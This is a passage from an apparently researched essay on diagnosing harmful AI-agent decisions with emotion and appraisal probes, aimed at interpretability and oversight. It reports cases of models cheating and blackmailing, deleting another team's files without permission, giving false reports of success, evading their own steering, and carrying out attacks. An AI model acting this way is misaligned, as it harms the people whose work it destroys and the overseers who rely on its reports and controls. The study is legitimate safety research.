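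Goldenberg and Gross also argue that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, which leaves no room for faster decisions or narrower attention. That is true of a single pass, but the number of passes an agent uses depends on how long it reasons and how often it retries. Qwen gave up on honest solutions sooner when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added task badness, and persisted longer when they subtracted it. This looks like a change in motivation over a whole episode, although the researchers maintained it artificially.

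Berg and Kaiser found another possible sign of motivation in one model, OLMo-2-32B. Given a tool for removing an unexplained "adjustment", the model used it on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, about 7 percent under random steering and 4 to 5 percent under positive steering. It rarely used a second tool, which let it give itself positive steering.

The later experiments answer part of the objection because they show lasting effects and changes in persistence, but they don't measure attention. Researchers could measure it by giving an agent 20 files to inspect after a series of failures and checking whether it opens fewer files unrelated to the problem. They would need to compare natural failures with steering, because a state that affects behavior only at ten times its usual strength would not meet Goldenberg and Gross's standard.

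For diagnosis, whether a representation controls decisions matters more than whether it should be called an "emotion". But a representation of an emotion may not reflect the model's own state, which makes diagnosis harder. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. A "desperate" reading in the disk agent might come from a desperate colleague's email.

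Timing helps to separate these cases. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings taken just before Claude's reply predicted the emotion in that reply better than readings from the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). Some directions may also respond specifically to what happens to the model. Berg and Kaiser report that the direction in *The Pain Axis* (2026), extracted from 25 open models, responds to harm aimed at the model rather than the user.

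### Finding the judgment that went wrong

An engineer can't tell from a high "desperate" reading what to fix. The agent may be unable to reach its goal, have lost control of the situation or be running out of time. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* notes that the same pattern led to cheating in one situation and blackmail in another. Some harmful decisions may not involve desperation. If the disk agent wrongly believes it has a working backup, it can delete another team's files while "calm" is high.

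Separate probes for the main appraisals could narrow down the cause, but this is still largely a proposal. Tak and colleagues built appraisal probes but tested them on emotion labels rather than decisions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did study decisions, but they measured only how well a task was going. A full set of probes for an agent would also cover control, responsibility and norms.

Suppose the disk agent deletes another team's folder, which has no backup, without permission. The readings just before the deletion could point to different faults:

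| Probe readings before the deletion | Likely fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low for "another team needs this" | The agent missed or misread the edit history | Make it check who uses the folder |
| High for "the files can be restored" | It overestimated its control | Make it test the backup |
| Low for "this breaks a rule" | It didn't know the policy or didn't apply it | Check permissions outside the model |
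| Accurate for all three, and high for "the goal is blocked" | It gave the deadline too much weight | Change the training or require approval |

Engineers could build such probes from pairs of work episodes that differ in a single fact. One pair might describe the same deletion, with a backup that was tested in one episode and failed in the other. The wording needs to vary, or the probe may learn to detect the word "failed" instead of a lack of control. Training the probe on episodes about emails and payments, then testing it on episodes about folders, would show whether it can detect control in a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

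Engineers could use Tak and colleagues' formula to remove the other appraisals from each direction, and the method from *Breaking Bad* to remove emotions. But removing all the overlap could discard part of the judgment, since blocked goals and desperation naturally go together. Testing each probe with and without the overlap would be safer.

The probes would then have to pass a test of their effect on decisions. Subtracting the direction for "the files can be restored" should make the disk agent ask the owner or create a backup before it deletes a shared folder, but should have little effect on how it handles a scratch folder that nobody needs. If steering makes the agent refuse both deletions, the direction probably represents general caution instead of control. The test should also check that the agent still reads the backup log correctly, since Qwen's false reports of success show that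 steering can damage perception while appearing to improve behavior.

Even good probes would produce many false alarms. In an invented example, an alarm catches 70 percent of harmful runs but also goes off in 30 percent of harmless ones. If one run in 100 is harmful, the alarm goes off in about 30 of them, and only about 2 percent of those alarms are correct. Such an alarm could trigger a quick check, such as testing the backup, but it would be a poor reason to shut the agent down. It should also outperform simpler methods, such as counting failed attempts or asking a second model.

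Probes would be especially useful where a model's actions don't match its answers, as in Claude Mythos 5's attacks. If a probe for harm to others gave a high reading during an attack, the model probably registered the harm but gave it too little weight. If the reading was low during the attack and rose only when someone asked about the harm, the model may not have considered it while working. A low reading could also mean that the probe doesn't work in that setting, so researchers would first have to show that it detects harm in other runs of the same exercise.
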